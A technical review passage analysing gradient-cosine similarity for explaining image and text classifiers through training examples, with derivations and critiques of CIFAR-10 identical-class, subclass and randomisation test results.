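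Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, use the diagonal form as the basis for a theory of training and support the theory with measurements on several networks, including a residual network trained on handwritten digits. In their model, the number that multiplies the identity becomes larger during training for two images of the same class than for two of different classes. Where this holds, both the residual factor and the image factor are larger for same-class pairs.

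Hanawa and colleagues checked the role of the residual in their CIFAR-10 network. For each test image, they drew one random training image of the same class and one of a different class, then compared the distributions of the gradient cosine and the residual cosine. They concluded that the residual cosine is essential in deep networks as well. Because they compared distributions over random pairs, the check does not show how closely the two cosines agree for a given pair or at the top of a ranking.

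### Inside a convolutional layer

A convolutional layer applies the same small filters at every position of an image. Let $u_t$ be the patch of the layer's input at position $t$, written out as one long vector, and let $V$ hold the filters, one per row. The layer's output at that position is $V u_t$. Let $\delta_t$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to that output, usually called the backpropagated error. Each position uses the same weights, so their contributions add up:

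$$\nabla_V\,\ell = \sum_t \delta_t\, u_t^\top$$

*Efficient Per-Example Gradient Computations in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Rochette, Manoel and Tramel, 2019) derives this sum for one-dimensional inputs. *Scaling up Differentially Private Deep Learning with Fast Per-Example Gradient Clipping* (2020) computes the two-dimensional version by first cutting the image into patches. The formula reduces to the outer product of the final layer when there is only one position.

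For two images, the dot product of these gradients is

$$\sum_t \sum_{t'} (\delta_t \cdot \delta'_{t'})\,(u_t \cdot u'_{t'})$$

The dot product of two images' gradients in a convolutional layer is a sum over every pair of positions, one from each image. A $3 \times 3$ filter that stays inside a $32 \times 32$ image has 900 positions, so the sum has 810,000 terms. An ear at the top left of one photograph can therefore match an ear at the bottom right of another, but a pair contributes strongly only if both the patches and the errors are large and aligned. Each term is the product of an error factor and an image factor, but the sum generally does not split this way. Two images can also have matching gradients in a convolutional layer without matching activations, because the gradient retains only a total over positions. Charpiat and colleagues draw this conclusion for their own similarity measure,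 and it applies here too.

The residual enters through $\delta_t$. Let $B_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of the class scores with respect to the layer's output at position $t$. Then $\delta_t = B_t^\top r$, so the error at every position of every layer is a linear function of the same $C$ numbers. At the feature vector, the error is

$$W^\top r = (1-p_y)\Big(\sum_c q_c\, w_c - w_y\Big)$$

where $w_c$ is the row of $W$ for class $c$. For a photograph labelled "cat", this is an average of the wrong classes' rows minus the cat row, times the model's uncertainty. Any two images labelled "cat" share the term with the cat row, which tends to align their errors.

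In earlier layers, the backpropagated error depends more on the image. The error passes only through ReLU units that were active for that image, so two cat images that activate different units produce different errors in the early layers, even if their residuals are identical.

### Layers with long gradients dominate

The dot product of two whole gradients is the sum of the dot products in each layer. Writing $g_l$ for the part of the gradient that belongs to layer $l$,

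$$\cos(g,g') = \sum_l \frac{\lVert g_l\rVert\,\lVert g'_l\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}\,\cos(g_l,g'_l)$$

Each layer's cosine contributes to the total score in proportion to the product of the lengths of the two gradients being compared in that layer. Suppose a network has two layers, and for every image the first layer's gradient has length 10 and the second's has length 1. Training image A has a cosine with the query of 0.1 in the first layer and 0.9 in the second, so its total score is 0.11. Training image B has cosines of 0.5 and 0.2, so its total score is 0.50. B ranks first despite its lower cosine in the second layer, because the first layer has 100 times the weight.

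The final layer's share of the score therefore depends on the length of its gradient, which the number of parameters predicts poorly. If 160 final-layer weights have large derivatives, they can contribute more to the score than thousands of filter weights with small derivatives.

### The same predictions with different scores

Gradient lengths depend partly on how the network's weights are scaled, which is arbitrary. *Path-SGD* (2015) shows that in a ReLU network, multiplying the weights into a unit by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number leaves every prediction unchanged, because the next layer cancels the change in the unit's output. But the gradient of the incoming weights is divided by that number, and the gradient of the outgoing weights is multiplied by it.

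Applying this to the two-layer example, with a factor of 10 for every unit between the layers, gives the first layer's gradients length 1 and the second's length 10. Image A's score rises from 0.11 to 0.89, and image B's falls from 0.50 to 0.20. This reverses the ranking, although the network's output is the same for every input.

The same rescaling can strengthen the class signal. If the last hidden layer uses ReLU, scaling up its features and scaling down $W$ by the same factor can make the final layer's gradient arbitrarily long. The total cosine then approaches the final layer's cosine, which is the product of the residual cosine and the feature cosine. The label's influence on the score therefore depends partly on how the weights are scaled, even when the network computes the same function.

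Modern convolutional networks have this freedom too. *Learning to Compare Neural Representations from Parameterized Computation Graphs* (2026) rescales residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. For each channel, it multiplies the scale and shift of a batch-normalisation layer by a factor and divides the matching weights of the next convolution by the same factor, so the rescaling cancels before the end of the block.

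In *Same Function, Different Gradients*, Kim (2026) studies such changes mainly in transformers, where scaling up an attention head's query weights and scaling down its key weights has no effect on the output. Kim proves that if a network's components can be independently rescaled in this way and have nonzero gradients, the scales can be chosen to rank the components by gradient length in any order. In 66 tests on text classifiers, rescaling left a median of one of the three top-ranked heads in place. These results are about gradient lengths, which affect the cosine through the layer shares.

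Such extreme rescalings are rare in ordinary trained models. Kim examined eight public models and found that scales between 0.837 and 1.077 were enough to balance their paired weights. However, engineers sometimes rescale a model deliberately when compressing it, using methods that shift scale from one layer to the next before rounding the weights.

It is debatable whether this dependence is a defect. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey of these transformations, points out that gradient descent also depends on the parametrisation, and *Path-SGD* found a large gap in training performance on handwritten digits between balanced and unbalanced starting weights. The actual parameters are the right ones to use when asking what a further training step on this network would do, but the dependence is a problem when asking which images the learned function treats as alike.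 Charpiat and colleagues note that natural gradients, which correct for the Fisher information, would remove this dependence.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, measured how far such changes can move a similarity ranking in a small convolutional network that classified 68% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Cain multiplied the feature vectors by an invertible matrix and the final layer's weights by its inverse. Every predicted class stayed the same, but the cosine between two images' features shifted by 0.05 on average. Images kept about eight of their ten nearest neighbours (an overlap of 0.72, counted as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours on either list). A stronger distortion, which stretched some directions 20 times as much as others, lowered the overlap to about 0.63 and changed the nearest neighbour for about 37% of images.

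Cain measured features, not gradients, but the product formula shows what happens to the final layer's gradient. A change of basis at this layer changes the feature factor, as in the experiment, but not the residual factor, because the probabilities stay the same. It can therefore change which cat ranks first much more easily than it can rank a truck above all the cats.

### Using only part of the gradient

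The full gradient of a network with 12,000 parameters takes almost no memory to store. For large models, researchers either keep the gradients of only some layers or compress the whole gradient by random projection. Random projection multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns and approximately preserves dot products.

Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared the two on a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, for which one gradient takes 4.7 gigabytes. They rewrote 988 fine-tuning examples and tested whether the gradient cosine could pick out the original from five candidates with similar wording, where guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In one version, another model paraphrased both the prompt and the answer. In the other, the fine-tuned model wrote its own answer to the paraphrased prompt.

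| Part of the gradient | Paraphrased answer | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 99.3% | 21.8% |
| Best small set of components | 99.8% | about 36% |
| Attention value weights (average over layers) | 98.0% | 19.8% |
| Feed-forward gate weights (average over layers) | 99.2% | 25.6% |

Random projection to 1% of the gradient's size gave almost the same cosines as the full gradient for paraphrased answers, with a similarity of at least 0.999. It also reproduced the full gradient's failures. Selecting components improved the score, and accuracy on paraphrased answers peaked with less than 5% of the parameters. Hinterleitner and colleagues chose the components by their accuracy on this same task, so some of the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Selection took about 4 hours of computation, compared with more than 900 for the projections, or an estimated 300 with stored gradients.

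Which layers work best depends on the task. When the model wrote its own answers, the first and last layers did best and the middle layers did worst. In *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, Vitel and Chhabra (2025) found nearly the opposite when they used influence scores, including gradient cosine, to find harmful training examples in text-classification data with added noise. When they removed the 30% of examples that scored worst and retrained the model, scores from the middle attention layers gave better results. They also warn that averaging scores over layers lets a few large values dominate, and adding up each layer's ranking of the examples often worked better.

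*Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) learns how much weight to give each group of parameters. Across three image datasets and two attribution methods, the learned weights closely resembled one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.845. This suggests that some layers are consistently more informative for that kind of model.

In an image classifier, the choice of layers also determines how much the label affects gradient similarity. With only the final layer's gradients, the exact product formula and the bound on the residual factor hold again, but the comparison omits all the information in the convolutional filters' gradients about where two images' patches and errors agree.

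## Retrieval tests on CIFAR-10: how often the top-scoring example has the predicted class

For a whole network, no theorem guarantees that the top-scoring training image has the query's class, so how often it does is an empirical question. Hanawa and colleagues ran the main experiment, the identical class test, in which a query passes if the highest-scoring training image has the class that the network predicted. CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so about 10% of queries would pass if training images were picked at random.

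Hanawa and colleagues motivate the test by arguing that users who see implausible explanations, such as "This is a cat because it resembles this dog", will start to ignore even correct predictions, because people tend to abandon an algorithm once they have seen it make mistakes. They call the test a minimal requirement, which a score must pass but which doesn't prove the score is good. No people judged the explanations, so only this argument links the test to what users find convincing. Bacha and George put more weight on the results, treating success on this test and its two companion tests as ensuring that the top examples are "meaningful from a human perspective".

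One objection to the identical class test is that an accurate explanation can fail it. Suppose the training set contains a photograph of a dog mislabelled "cat", and the network's features for a new dog are closest to that photograph. Showing it to the user would reveal something true about the network, but the query would fail the test. The test measures whether an explanation looks plausible, and an accurate explanation of a flawed network may look implausible.

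### The networks and the procedure

The small network has six convolutional layers with 16 channels each, and a pooling layer after every second one. It then averages each channel over all positions, which leaves 16 features for the final layer. Hanawa and colleagues also tested MobileNetV2, a deeper network with 2.2 million parameters. The small network classified 72% of test images correctly, and MobileNetV2 classified 89% correctly.

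They trained each network first on all 50,000 training images, because accuracy dropped sharply without this stage, and then on a random 5,000. Only those 5,000 images were candidates for retrieval. They drew 500 test images as queries and repeated the procedure ten times, for a total of 5,000 queries per network. They left the influence function and the Fisher kernel out of the MobileNetV2 tests because even approximately inverting the matrices took too long.

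Because of the two-stage training, the scores cover only a tenth of the images the network learned from. The other 45,000 also shaped the network, so the top-scoring image is at best the most relevant one in that tenth. This matters less for a test that only checks labels, because each class still has about 500 candidates.

The test counts a retrieval as correct when the top-scoring training image has the class the network predicted, even if that prediction is wrong. Gradient cosine met this criterion for 99% of queries, but the network misclassified 28% of them. If the test had used the true class, the same rankings would have succeeded only about 72% of the time.

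### The results

The table gives the share of queries that passed. In the top-10 version, a query passes only if all ten highest-scoring images have the predicted class.

| Score | Small network, top 1 | Small network, top 10 | MobileNetV2, top 1 | MobileNetV2, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.71 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.78 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
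| Cosine of all hidden activations | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.97 | 0.84 |
| Fisher kernel | 0.20 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Influence function | 0.10 | 0.00 | – | – |
| Input cosine | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

On the small network, the gradient cosine scores far higher than every other measure in the table. Hanawa and colleagues tested it on 13 combinations of model and dataset, covering images, text and tabular data. Its success rate averaged 0.996 and never fell below 0.97.

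That 0.99, however, should be compared with the result for the residual cosine, which uses only predicted probabilities and labels and would pass every query because of the bound of one half. Gradients from the whole network therefore did very slightly worse on this test than the residual cosine. The 0.99 does show that the layers before the final one rarely overturn the class signal. Such reversals are algebraically possible, but they happened for about one query in a hundred.

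The top-10 results also show how the failures are distributed. If each of the ten places independently had a 0.99 chance of matching, all ten would match for about 90% of queries, close to the measured 92%. The same calculation for the feature cosine gives 8%, since $0.78^{10}$ is about 0.08, but the measured figure is 33%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated on particular test images whose feature neighbours have mixed labels, while other images have neighbours that all share the predicted label.

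### When plain features do as well

The gradient cosine's lead disappears on the more accurate network, MobileNetV2. There, the cosine of last-layer features passed essentially every query, and in the top-10 test it scored 0.98 against the gradient cosine's 0.92. The unnormalised dot product of features matched the feature cosine on both tests, though it had scored only 0.20 and 0.04 on the small network.

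A likely explanation is how well each network fits its training images. The feature cosine ignores labels and finds a training image whose features are similar to the query's, so the network usually predicts the same class for both. When it does, the query passes only if the training image's label matches that prediction. A network with 16 features and 72% test accuracy probably misclassifies many training images, and a query is likely to fail when its nearest neighbour is one of them. A network that fits nearly all its training images has few such neighbours.

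On this account, the gradient cosine does better on the small network because of cases in which an image's features and its label disagree. A training image of a dog that the network mistakes for a cat may have features very close to those of a query classified as "cat", so the feature cosine returns it. The gradient cosine also compares residuals, and the two residuals are computed from different labels, so another image usually scores higher. Whether that's an improvement depends on what the user wanted, since the result is a more plausible explanation but leaves out an image that the network represents as similar.

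The identical class test therefore can't show that gradients are generally better than features for image classifiers. On MobileNetV2, anyone choosing by this test alone would pick the features, which also take much less compute and storage.

### A few images with very long gradients

The dot products fail for a different reason. Hanawa and colleagues plotted the gradient lengths of all candidate images for the small network and marked the ones that each score selected. Images with extremely long gradients were scarce, but the gradient dot product, the Fisher kernel and the influence function selected only those. (For the last two, the relevant length is that of the gradient after multiplication by $F^{-1/2}$ or $H^{-1/2}$, since both scores are ordinary dot products of the reweighted gradients.)

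They also showed training images that the dot products returned repeatedly for queries of various classes. These images had gradients with large norms. Barshan and colleagues had proposed RelatIF to deal with the same problem.

Returning the same images across queries also explains pass rates near chance. If a score returned one photograph of a truck for every query, it would pass only when the network predicted "truck", which is about 10% of the time and matches the influence function's result. If the score returned either that truck or one frog, and always chose the right one when the network predicted "truck" or "frog", it would pass 20% of the time, as the Fisher kernel did. The real selections were surely less regular than in these examples.

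Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the angle between the gradients seems to have had a negligible effect on these three scores. That fits the influence function, but it's too strong for the gradient dot product, which passed the test on 71% of queries with the small network. Gradient length alone can't explain that result. A network that misclassifies many training images has long gradients in every class, and among images with similarly long gradients, those with the query's label still tend to score higher because of the angle.

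The MobileNetV2 result supports this reading. The gradient dot product dropped to 0.26 on that network, although it is much more accurate. If a network fits most of its training images almost perfectly, their gradients are close to zero, and the gradients of the few images it gets wrong are larger by a much greater factor. As the fit improves, fewer images have gradients long enough to rank first because of their length, and it becomes less likely that one of them has the predicted class. The gradient cosine scored 0.99 on both networks.

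The same failure occurs with text. Hanawa and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to sort news headlines into four topics, and it correctly classified "kerry widens lead in california, poll finds" as world news. For this headline, the influence function returned a story about a Greek judoka's death, labelled "sports", and the feature cosine returned a hurricane warning labelled "science and technology". The gradient cosine returned another Reuters poll on Bush and Kerry, labelled "world".

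A second headline, about people who couldn't take part in Google's stock market flotation, shows that a matching class can mean little. The gradient cosine returned a story about Google News in China, while a plain comparison of the inputs returned one about insiders getting rich from the same flotation. Both stories have the right label and so pass the test, but most readers would call the story about insiders a better match.

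### Is normalising enough?

If long gradients cause the failures, removing length from the other scores should repair them. Hanawa and colleagues tried replacing the dot product with a cosine and, separately, using the negative squared distance between the two vectors, so that the closest vector scores highest. The table gives the top-1 results for the small network.

| Vectors compared | Dot product | Negative squared distance | Cosine |
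|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Gradients reweighted by $F^{-1/2}$ (Fisher kernel) | 0.20 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Gradients reweighted by $H^{-1/2}$ (influence function) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Last-layer features | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Raw pixels | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The cosine scores higher than the dot product in every row, and much higher in three. For the Fisher kernel, normalising accounts for nearly all the difference between failure and success, although the normalised kernel still reached only 0.54 in the top-10 test.

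The distance works because it charges for length:

$$-\lVert g - g'\rVert^2 = 2\,g\cdot g' - \lVert g\rVert^2 - \lVert g'\rVert^2$$

A longer training gradient $g'$ raises the first term in proportion to its length, but the last term subtracts the square of that length, so training images with very long gradients score low. But if the query's gradient is short, every training image with a gradient near zero is close to it, whatever its class. This may be why the distance did worse than the cosine in the top-10 test (0.80 against 0.92).

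Normalising barely improved the influence function. Its cosine version, which Hanawa and colleagues identify with RelatIF, passed 12% of queries, barely above chance. Long gradients therefore can't be its only problem, and the paper's analysis doesn't explain what else is wrong.

The computation is more suspect than the idea. The inverse of $H$ greatly magnifies directions in which the training loss is nearly flat, so small approximation errors in those directions become large. A linear classifier of the same images also gave results that point to the computation. For a linear classifier, the Hessian and the Fisher information are in theory the same matrix, provided the Fisher information is computed from the model's own predicted probabilities. The two cosines should therefore agree, but they scored 0.13 and 0.99. The approximate inversion or a different way of estimating $F$ could produce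 that gap, but the underlying formulas could not. On the two text datasets, the cosine version of the influence function passed at least 96% of queries.

RelatIF does well on CIFAR-10 in the form closest to its original derivation, although the line marked "relative influence function" in Hanawa and colleagues' results, read alone, suggests that it fails. Barshan and colleagues derived RelatIF with $F$ in place of $H$. In that form it is the cosine version of the Fisher kernel, which passed the test for 93% of queries on the small network.

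### Random pairs and the top of the ranking

Hanawa and colleagues support their explanation by plotting the gradient and residual cosines of the random same-class and different-class pairs described in the previous section. The bound of one half guarantees which side of 0.5 each residual cosine falls on, so only the gradient cosines are informative. They have no such guarantee once the gradient includes the convolutional layers.

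However, comparing random pairs is a much easier test than the identical class test. The identical class test compares the best of about 500 images with the predicted class to the best of about 4,500 images without it, so the outcome depends on rare high scores in the second group. Suppose each image of another class had a one in a thousand chance of beating the best image of the right class, independently of the rest. This would barely show in a plot of random pairs, yet the query would fail 99% of the time. For a failure rate of 1%, the chance per image would have to be around one in 450,000.

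Scores for similar images are not independent, so the true figure will differ, but the retrieval results are clearly much stronger evidence of separation than the plot. The residual explains the typical difference between the two groups. However, neither the derivation for linear models nor the random pairs can explain why exceptions are so rare when the image-dependent part of the gradient varies so much from pair to pair.

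### A similarity without the residual

One way to test the residual's role is to leave it out. Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues (2024), in *DualView*, did so for other reasons while comparing attribution methods on a ResNet-18, a standard residual network, trained on CIFAR-10. They adapted the similarity of Charpiat and colleagues, which uses gradients of the network's outputs. For a query $x$ with predicted class $c$ and a training image $x_i$ with label $y_i$, the score is

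$$\frac{\nabla s_c(x)\cdot \nabla s_{y_i}(x_i)}{\lVert \nabla s_{y_i}(x_i)\rVert}$$

where $s_c$ is the network's score for class $c$. Dividing by the query's gradient length as well would not change the ranking, so this ranks training images exactly as the cosine between the two output gradients would.

Computing the full score took more than an hour and a half for a single CIFAR-10 query, so Yolcu and colleagues used random projection to compress every gradient to 128 numbers. For two perpendicular gradients, this compression gives a typical error of about 0.09 in the cosine. In the identical class test with compressed gradients, the top-scoring training image had the predicted class for 86.8% of 4,000 test images.

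The output-gradient score, which leaves out the residual, reached 0.868 on CIFAR-10, 12 points below the gradient cosine's 99%. The missing residual may not explain that gap, because *DualView*'s own attribution method, which works quite differently, also scored exactly 0.868. On handwritten digits, that method, the output-gradient score and its compressed version all scored 0.979. No method in *DualView*'s tests did better on either dataset. These ties suggest a ceiling, probably set by the network's accuracy.

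The construction of the *DualView* method makes the case stronger. It keeps the trained network up to the last hidden layer and replaces the final layer with a support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights depend only on the training examples near or beyond the boundaries between classes. Each class's weights are then a weighted sum of training feature vectors, so the score of class $c$ splits into one contribution per training image:

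$$\text{contribution of } x_i = \begin{cases} a_i\; h_i\cdot h & \text{if } y_i = c\\ -b_i\; h_i\cdot h & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ and $h_i$ are the feature vectors of the query and the training image, and $a_i$ and $b_i$ are never negative. A standard ResNet-18 averages the outputs of ReLU units to get its features, so $h_i\cdot h$ can't be negative either. Images of class $c$ therefore contribute zero or more, and all other images contribute zero or less. If any image of class $c$ has a positive contribution, the top-scoring image belongs to class $c$.

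The method always returns a training example from the predicted class, so it should have passed every query if Yolcu and colleagues had compared that example's label with the predicted class, as they say they did. Its result of 0.868 makes more sense if they used the true class, because the method would then be right exactly as often as the network. Support vector machines built on the same features reached test accuracies of up to 86.3% on CIFAR-10 and 98.2% on handwritten digits, close to the ceiling for each dataset.

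If this inference is correct, the output-gradient score also returned an image of the predicted class for nearly every query. The 0.868 would then correspond to the 72% that the gradient cosine would have scored on Hanawa and colleagues' small network against true labels, and the apparent loss of 12 points would come from scoring against true labels instead of predicted classes.

The score omits the residual, but class agreement still depends on the labels, because the label decides which output of the training image to differentiate. In the final layer, the gradient of $s_c$ has the feature vector in row $c$ and zeros in every other row. The final layer's part of the dot product is therefore $h\cdot h_i$ if the training label equals the predicted class, and exactly zero otherwise. Fort and Ganguli found that gradients of different classes' scores are also nearly perpendicular on average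 when they include the earlier layers. Charpiat and colleagues designed their similarity to exclude labels, but this adaptation reintroduces them. The experiment shows that a label can control the ranking even without the residual.

Scores for influence functions vary so much with the choice of network and layers that they are weak evidence about the method in general. Yolcu and colleagues used only the final layer, to save time, and scored 0.835 on CIFAR-10, close to the apparent ceiling. Hanawa and colleagues had used all the parameters of their small network and scored 0.10, which is chance level. On handwritten digits, the final-layer version scored only 0.107, which Yolcu and colleagues tentatively attribute to that network's much smaller final layer.

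The later version of the work, *DualXDA*, includes the predicted class in the test's formula and measures the average share of the top five images that have that class, instead of checking only the top image. It also adds the gradient cosine to the comparison, again using gradients compressed to 128 numbers. Yolcu and colleagues report that their method did best on this test whatever the setting of its one adjustable parameter. This result is almost guaranteed when the features are non-negative and each class has enough contributing images, because an image's label fixes the sign of its contribution before the method compares any features.

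## Subclass tests and controls: what the score finds beyond the label

The gradient cosine uses the labels of both images, so it could find training examples of the same class from the labels alone, regardless of what the network has learned about the images. One test is to change the network or the query's label and check whether the score still finds examples of the same class. Another is to use labels that don't reveal the original classes and check whether the score still finds examples of the same original class.

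### A weak model, a changed label and an untrained network

Hanawa and colleagues ran one such control, though they did not present it as one. Besides two convolutional networks, they trained a logistic regression directly on CIFAR-10 pixels. It classified only 35% of test images correctly, yet gradient cosine scored 1.00 on the identical class test, and 1.00 again when all ten top images had to match the test image's class. The convolutional networks had accuracies of 72% and 89%, and gradient cosine scored 0.99 for both networks. The pass rate is therefore almost no guide to how well a model has learned its task.

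For a logistic regression, the gradient cosine is exactly the residual cosine times the cosine of the two images' pixels. The pixel cosine alone passed on 26% of queries, so nearly all of the success comes from the residual. The model misclassified 65% of test images, and the score paired nearly all of these with a training image from the class the model had wrongly predicted, such as a truck for a frog classified as a truck.

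A second control changes the query's label but keeps the photograph and the network fixed. The algebra for the final layer predicts the outcome. The cat photograph from the earlier example has probabilities (0.70, 0.28, 0.02) for cat, dog and truck. The table gives its residual cosines with two training images that the model fits well.

| Training image | Query labelled "cat" | Query labelled "truck" |
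|---|---|---|
| Cat, probabilities (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | 0.99 | −0.42 |
| Truck, probabilities (0.02, 0.08, 0.90) | 0.27 | 0.84 |

Changing one word moves the truck from second place to first. With only two classes, changing the label flips the sign of every score in every layer, which reverses the whole ranking.

It is less certain how often this would happen in a full network with ten classes, because the 0.99 comes from queries that carried their predicted labels. Suppose the model is 98% sure that a photograph shows a cat, and we label it "truck". A training image of a dog that the model mistakes for a cat then has a residual cosine of about 0.48 with the query, compared with 0.66 for the well-fitted truck. The dog scores higher if its features are 1.4 times as similar to the query's as the truck's are. The top-ranked example should therefore fail to match an arbitrary label somewhat more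 often than a predicted one.

Hanawa and colleagues did not try this. The nearest published case is Bacha and George's diagnosis of their network's errors. They took a photograph of a sheep that the network had misclassified as a dog, kept the true label "sheep", and looked for the training images with the lowest gradient cosines. One was a dalmatian and another showed a dog and a sheep together. By the argument above, labelling the query "dog" instead would tend to move such images from the bottom of the list towards the top.

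The third control is an untrained network. If random weights give every class about the same probability, the residual cosine is negative for any image whose label differs from the query's. With ReLU features, the final layer's gradient cosine would therefore pass the identical class test even without training. This is again a deduction, and the closest experiment is Zhao and colleagues' label-reading attack, which also used untrained networks but did not rank images.

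Shuffling the training labels would not expose the problem either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that explain predictions by scoring input features, describes a check in which researchers retrain a model on permuted labels and see whether its explanations change. The gradient cosine's explanations would change, because the score depends on the labels. But the method would still return images with the predicted label, even though the labels no longer had anything to do with the images.

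### The model randomisation test

Hanawa and colleagues used random weights for a different test. They ranked the training images once with the trained network and once with a randomised one, then compared the two rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. A score that depends on what the network learned should give a correlation near 0. The pixel cosine gives exactly 1 because it doesn't use the network.

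The gradient cosine passed, with correlations of 0.01 on the small CIFAR-10 network and −0.02 on MobileNetV2, both within the range counted as indistinguishable from zero (−0.088 to 0.088). The cosine of all hidden activations had a correlation of 0.09 on the small network but 0.78 on handwritten digits, where training evidently changed its ranking little.

This result is puzzling for a score that favours images with the query's label, because if both networks rank those images first, their rankings should agree to some extent. If each ranking put those images first and were otherwise random, the correlation would be $3f(1-f)$, where $f$ is the share of images with the query's label. For ten equal classes this gives 0.27, far above the measured value.

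The likely explanation is that the two rankings used different query labels. The query's label is a prediction, and a randomised network makes its own predictions, which would agree with the trained network's about one time in ten. When they disagree, the two rankings favour different classes, and in the same simple model the correlation is −0.03. Averaged over both cases, it is zero:

$$0.1 \times 0.27 + 0.9 \times (-0.03) = 0$$

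This remains an inference because the definition of the test does not specify which network supplies the label, but results on other data support it. With the four topics of the news dataset, a fixed label would give a correlation of about 0.56, but Hanawa and colleagues measured 0.01 for a recurrent network and 0.04 for a logistic regression.

If the inference is right, a score computed from the labels alone would also pass, so the low correlation is not evidence that the gradient cosine reflects what the network learned about images.

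The test is easy to pass for other reasons too. The influence function passed on the small network, with a correlation of −0.04, although it found the predicted class no more often than chance. A score that ordered the images at random would do equally well. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness in tests of pixel heat maps, where maps of random noise easily get good results.

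### Merging ten classes into two

The identical subclass test removes most of the advantage a score gets from matching labels. Hanawa and colleagues randomly assigned each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to one of two new labels, A or B, so cats and trucks might both be A. They then trained networks to tell A from B. For each test image the network classified correctly, the score passed if the top-scoring training image came from the same original class. The original classes were not used to train the network or compute the score.

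A score that depended only on the new labels would pass about 20% of the time, because each label covers five original classes on average. With two labels, the residual cosine depends only on the labels, so any pass rate above 20% must come from the images. The table gives the pass rates, and its first row gives each model's accuracy at telling A from B.

| | Small network | MobileNetV2 | Logistic regression |
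|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A and B | 84% | 92% | 71% |
| Gradient cosine | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.39 |
| Cosine of all hidden activations | 0.50 | 0.71 | – |
| Cosine of last-layer features | 0.33 | 0.32 | – |
| Input cosine | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence function | 0.06 | – | 0.08 |

The gradient cosine finds more than the label. On the small network, it passed the subclass test more than twice as often as a score based only on the label would. Hanawa and colleagues conclude that the residual helps mainly with the identical class test and that the rest of the gradient is essential for the subclass test.

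But the logistic regression in the last column makes the small network's 0.43 look less impressive. With two labels, and if pixel values are never negative, the logistic regression's gradient cosine returns the image with the closest pixels among those that share the query's label. This choice doesn't depend on what the model has learned, and it passed 39% of the time. The small network's gradients, taken over 12,000 trained parameters, did four points better, though the comparison is rough because each model is tested only on images it classified correctly. MobileNetV2, at 0.54, is clearly above the logistic regression baseline.

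The cosine of all hidden activations beat the gradient cosine on both networks without using any labels. The gradient cosine's use of labels strongly favoured candidates from the correct half of the ten original classes, while the activation cosine had no such help. Discarding every candidate with the wrong new label could not lower the activation cosine's pass rate, because no such candidate has the right original class. Its lead in comparing the images themselves is therefore at least as large as the table shows.

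No score did well across the top ten images. With the gradient cosine, all ten came from the query's original class for 1% of the small network's queries and 6% of MobileNetV2's. With the activations, the figures were 2% and 16%. A user who looks through ten images will usually find some that match the query only in the merged label.

On the other datasets, both the pass rates and the baselines are higher. On handwritten digits, the gradient cosine scored 0.97 with the small network, while comparing raw pixels scored 0.95. On news headlines, the gradient cosine scored 0.65 with the recurrent network, compared with 0.54 for the last-layer features and 0.59 for the activations. That dataset has only four topics, so matching the merged label alone would pass nearly half the time. Hanawa and colleagues note that the gradient cosine did particularly well on text, while the activations did well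 on images.

A low pass rate could be due to the network rather than the score. Training a network to tell A from B does not directly train it to separate cats from trucks if both are labeled A. If the network treats them alike, a truck is an accurate explanation for its prediction on a cat. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this by plotting the hidden activations in two dimensions. The digits formed fairly clear clusters by original class, while the CIFAR-10 clusters were vague.

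The last-layer features of MobileNetV2 show the same effect. They passed the identical class test on nearly every query but the subclass test on only 32%, so most of the difference between a cat and a truck seems to be lost by the last layer. Earlier layers must still contain it, because the activations of all layers reached 71%. The gradient cosine, which also covers all layers, recovered only part of it.

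### A much higher score with output gradients

Yolcu and colleagues ran the subclass test on their ResNet-18. The compressed version of their output-gradient score found the right original class for 84.1% of CIFAR-10 test images, 30 points more than the gradient cosine on MobileNetV2.

With two merged labels, the residual contributes only a sign, so its absence from the output-gradient score is a weak explanation for the result. In the final layer, both scores rank images that share the query's label by the same feature cosine. They differ in earlier layers, where the gradient cosine compares gradients of the gap between the two class scores, while the output-gradient score uses the score for only one class. How much this matters is unknown, because nobody ran both scores on the same network in these tests.

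The experiments differ in other ways that could matter more. ResNet-18 is a different and larger network. Yolcu and colleagues also seem to have searched all 50,000 training images, which fits the memory they report for the compressed gradients. Hanawa and colleagues searched only 5,000, and a search over ten times as many images is likely to find a closer match. Yolcu and colleagues also do not specify how many merged labels they used. If they merged the ten classes into five pairs, choosing any image with the same merged label would pass the test 50% of the time. With more than two merged labels, the residual's direction could also differ between images with the same label, and the gradient cosine might then favour images that the model confuses with the same other labels over images that look alike.

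Comparisons within the *DualView* experiment are safer. On CIFAR-10, *DualView*'s own method and the influence function, which both used only the last layer, scored 0.486 and 0.480. The output-gradient score, which uses all layers, reached 0.841. On the identical class test, the three had been within about three points of each other. On handwritten digits, the output gradients scored 0.975 and the *DualView* method 0.663. Both research groups thus found that the information about original classes lies mostly before the last layer, and that the identical class test doesn't detect whether a score uses it.

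### Is a matching class convincing to users?

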